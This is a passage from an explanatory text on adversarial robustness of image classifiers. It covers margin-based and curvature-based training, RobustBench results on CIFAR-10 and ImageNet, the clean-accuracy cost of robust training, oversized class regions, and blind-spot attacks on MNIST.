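Training with a fixed budget allows the same size of perturbation for every picture, whatever its margin. For a picture with a small margin, the point of highest loss within the budget may lie well past the decision boundary, and lowering the loss there does not necessarily move the nearest part of the boundary.

MMA training tries to enlarge each picture's margin directly. The score gap is zero at the boundary point nearest the picture. If a small change in the weights raises the gap there, the boundary moves away by about the increase divided by the slope of the gap. In the earlier circle example, the gap for "inside" is 4 − x² − y². The boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is (2, 0), where the slope is 4. Changing the constant from 4 to 4.1 raises the gap at that point by 0.1, so the boundary should move by about 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the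 circle's radius does grow from 2 to about 2.025.

MMA training searches for the point on the decision boundary nearest to each correctly classified picture and trains on that point with the correct label. In effect, the perturbation size for each picture equals its current margin. The method stops enlarging a margin once it passes a set cap, and it uses the ordinary loss for misclassified pictures.

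Training can penalize the curvature of the loss instead of searching for adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proposed this in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). They add to the training loss the squared difference between the gradient of the loss at the picture and the gradient a short step away. If the gradient barely changes, the loss cannot rise much faster than the slope at the picture implies. A network with a low loss and a gentle slope at a picture then stays correct for some distance around it.

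On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists robust accuracies of 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, 41.4% for MMA training and 38.5% for the curvature penalty. The networks differ in size, and the curvature penalty used the smallest, a ResNet-18. But by 2022 a newer version of adversarial training had brought a ResNet-18 to 52.5% without extra data, so size alone does not explain the curvature penalty's low score. Measuring accuracy at a single distance may also understate the benefit of MMA training, which works on margins of every length up to its cap.

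### The largest gains are in fine patterns

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues again measured margins along broad and fine wave patterns after adversarial training. The table shows three of their networks, with the ℓ2 budget used for training and the accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 76.0% |
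| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.0% | 82.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.2% | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Margins were larger after adversarial training, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies. The change is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the standard network's margins had been about the same at low and high frequencies. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than any perturbation used in training, and they still grew.

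Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues decomposed the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in every epoch and found that they lay mostly in the low frequencies, with hardly any high-frequency content. The boundary therefore moved most in directions in which the perturbations had barely changed the training pictures.

The two Gaussian classes from the discussion of non-robust features show how this can happen with a linear rule. Along the first axis, which we will call a broad pattern, the classes are far apart and vary a lot. Along the second, a fine pattern, they are close together and vary little. Under attack, extra weight on a pattern helps only if it adds more to the score than it lets the attacker subtract. The table compares the most accurate rule with the linear rule that does best against attacks of length 0.5. Distances are for an example at the centre of its class.

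| | Most accurate rule | Best rule under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on broad and fine patterns | 1 and 40 | 1 and 0.2 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | about 0% | 69.5% |
| Margin | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Distance along the broad pattern alone | 5 | 1.0 |
| Distance along the fine pattern alone | 0.125 | 5 |

The strongest attack on the second rule points along its weights, so 96% of the perturbation's squared length lies in the broad pattern. Yet the distance to the boundary along the fine pattern has grown fortyfold. The rule hardly uses the fine pattern because an attack could exploit it, and as a result the strongest attack barely changes that pattern. The example does not fully match the measurements, since its boundary moves closer along the broad pattern, while the margins of the real networks also grew in low frequencies.

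Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the result differently. On their artificial dataset with two useful directions, moving the examples by a few tenths along one direction made the network stop using the other. They argue that adversarial training relies on the same sensitivity, and that small shifts in low frequencies keep the network from using high-frequency features it would otherwise use.

Adversarial training with perturbations confined to broad patterns would help distinguish the two accounts. In the linear example, when the attacker cannot change the fine pattern, the best rule doubles that pattern's weight to 80, and the distance along it shrinks to 0.11. If high-frequency margins still grew in a deep network trained this way, that would support the account based on sensitivity. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not run this test.

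One experiment tested whether the pattern comes from the network's design. It swapped the low and high frequencies in the data and transformed the attacker's limits so that the attack could reach exactly the same pictures as before. The perturbations then concentrated in high frequencies, and the largest margins moved to low ones, even on CIFAR-10. Design still has some influence, because DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% on ordinary pictures to 42.3% on swapped ones.

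### The best robust accuracies so far

The table shows the progress of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the leaderboard's ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. WideResNets are residual networks with wider layers, and the two numbers give their depth and width.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues' method | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
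| Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed that network as first on RobustBench.

Another entry, MeanSparse, is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal responses. It raises the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%, but it also masks gradients. When testers used a smooth stand-in for it, accuracy dropped to 73.1%, below that of the network without the add-on. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse's apparent 44.8% fell to 42.3%, compared with 42.7% for the original network.

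This matters for ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ distance is only 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a large transformer with MeanSparse at 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. Nothing comparable has confirmed MeanSparse's benefit on ImageNet, so a more cautious figure is 59.6%, the robust accuracy of the best ImageNet network without it in 2024.

Much of the progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the recent networks learn mainly from images made by image generators. One 2024 method, listed on the leaderboard both with and without synthetic images, reached 67.7% robust accuracy with 20 million of them and 57.1% without, on networks of similar size. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% with them and 85.3% without. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* mixed one real image with every seven synthetic ones for its record. A network it trained on synthetic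 images alone reached 71.7%. The paper reports 500 million training samples for the record, while the leaderboard lists 300 million synthetic images. The larger number may count the same images more than once.

More training compute also improves robustness, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) fitted a power law to robust accuracy against training compute and concluded that adding compute was neither effective nor efficient, given how fast electricity use grows. Synthetic data considerably improved the tradeoff between compute and robustness. A few months later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits* used scaling laws to better divide a fixed compute budget between network size and data. With the same training compute as the 2023 record, a network with 79 million weights instead of the record's 267 million reached 71.6% robust accuracy.

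The record network's robust accuracy of 73.7% gives little information about the size of individual margins. The network gets about 6% of test pictures wrong without any attack. Another 20% have an ℓ∞ margin of at most 8/255, and some of these margins could be a tenth of that. For the remaining 74%, the attacks found no error within 8/255, but the boundary may lie just beyond that distance or far away. This is one reason why the ranking of networks changes with the attack distance.

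The figure is also little guide to margins in other norms. An ℓ∞ margin of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 margin of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 perturbation can be concentrated in a single pixel value. The usual ℓ2 reference distance is 0.5, about sixteen times as large.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually don't report how accurate the same network would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel collected this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

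| Dataset and distance | Against the best standard network | Against the same or a similar design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much robust training lowers accuracy, since the best standard networks often have better designs and some were trained on far more data. The matched columns are fairer, but may understate the drop for the newest robust networks, which were trained on millions of synthetic images that their standard counterparts lacked.

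No linear rule can avoid the 14-point loss in the linear example, because the fine pattern is both informative and easy to reverse. Real photographs may contain many such patterns. Still, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed. Both rose on CIFAR-10 between Mądry and colleagues' network and the 2024 record, clean accuracy by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30.

Some researchers attribute part of the loss of clean accuracy to margins that grow more than they need to. In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing perturbation budgets. Robust accuracy rose by less and less, while clean accuracy kept falling. They argue that a uniform budget is too large for images near the boundary, whose perturbed versions end up among ordinary images of another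 class.

One remedy gives training pictures different perturbation budgets. A first network is trained with a budget of 8/255, and DeepFool estimates each training picture's ℓ∞ margin on it. Pictures that this network misclassifies get no perturbation. Among the rest, the 40% with the smallest margins get a budget equal to the largest margin in their group. The next 30% get the average margin of their group, and the 30% with the largest margins get the smallest margin in theirs. The new network is also trained to match the logits of a teacher network on clean pictures, which discourages the boundary from moving too far. The teacher is trained separately with a milder budget of 6/255.

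Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy at competitive robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. But their perturbation budgets are less tailored to individual images than the argument suggests. All fall between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the measured margins, so the most fragile images still receive perturbations larger than their own margins.

RobustBench allows a cleaner test of a related method, helper-based adversarial training, which adds examples with deliberately wrong labels to limit how far the boundary moves. On a small residual network with a million synthetic images, it reached 86.9% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 56.7% for another method with the same network design and amount of data. On a larger network, the gains were 0.8 and 0.2 points. Some of the margin in adversarially trained networks therefore seems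 unnecessary, but reducing it recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy.

A different approach keeps a standard network alongside a robust one and mixes their outputs. Two such ensembles on the leaderboard each reach 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%. A single robust network of the same design, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy.

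### When a margin is too wide

A large margin is a defect if a picture's true class changes before the network's label does. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental tradeoffs between invariance and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations*. As Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the experiment, Tramèr's team attacked an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. They changed what the digits looked like to people rather than trying to change the network's labels. For each digit, they took the nearest training picture of another class, aligned it with the original and kept only the differences that mattered. The network's labels then agreed with people's on only 60% of the altered digits.

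The certificate was correct, since the label was constant within that distance, but the distance was too large for the task. A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker lighten a black pixel to 0.4 and darken a white one to 0.6, which nearly erases a stroke. This result does not show that the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are too large, because a change of 8/255 can rarely turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog.

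Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for such insensitivity much farther from the original picture. Their search moves a source picture, such as a goose, towards a target picture, such as a terrier. At each step it drops the part of the move that lies along the gradient of the loss, so the network's confidence in "goose" hardly changes, and then adds a small correction that raises that confidence. They used about 1,000 ImageNet source pictures with five targets each. The table shows the root-mean-square difference in grey levels between the final pictures and their targets, and the average confidence in the source class over a triangle of blends between the source and two final pictures. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

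| Network | Difference from target | Confidence over the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.59 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse. The DeiT-S results do not support this, but the ResNet-50's confidence over the triangle does, especially since its confidence in the source pictures fell from 0.99 to 0.88.

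A picture that looks exactly like a terrier but that a network labels "goose" is an adversarial example for the terrier. The small differences from the target on standard networks are therefore another sign of small margins, and adversarial training made those differences about four times as large. Oversized class regions and fragile pictures are closely linked here, and adversarial training reduces both but removes neither. Even the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had class regions of far higher dimension than real photographs of a class.

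### Pictures unlike the training data

Adversarial training protects the neighbourhoods of training pictures, and a test picture may lie outside them. In their 2019 paper on the blind-spot attack, Zhang and colleagues used a network's internal responses to measure each test picture's average distance from its five nearest training pictures. They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often on pictures farther from the training data, although the network had classified all of these pictures correctly before the attack. Pictures unlike the training set may also be harder to classify, which would be another reason for them to lie near the boundary.

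Their second test changed the images slightly before the attack. On MNIST, they reduced the contrast of every digit and in some cases also lightened the image, which turned the black background dark grey. People can still read these digits easily, and the network's accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 succeeded on 9.7% of the original digits, 75.2% after a one-tenth reduction in contrast, and 99.95% after the strongest change. They repeated the attacks with the limit reduced in proportion to the contrast.

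Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sparse training data, but a simpler explanation fits the results. This network treats each pixel as nearly black or white. If its threshold lies just above the perturbation size of 0.3 used in training, an attack's success depends on how bright the attacker can make the background. The table lists some of their results in order of that brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

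| Background before the attack | Attack limit | Brightest possible background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

All thirteen combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested follow this order, and their results on Fashion MNIST follow it with one tiny exception. They also found that the altered digits were hardly any farther from the training set by their own measure, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on that distance. Whatever the explanation, the network had learned to resist the exact changes it trained on, and a harmless shift in brightness was enough to eliminate its margin.

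Training on digits with varied brightness would probably close this gap. Zhang and colleagues accept that adding data can remove some blind spots, but argue that no practical amount could cover all of them for complex photographs. The synthetic images used for CIFAR-10 partly test that claim. Mądry and colleagues' network withstands AutoAttack at 8/255 on 51% of the test pictures it classifies correctly, compared with 79% for the 2024 record network. The record network was trained with 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has real ones, but it is also much larger, so the improvement is not due to data alone.
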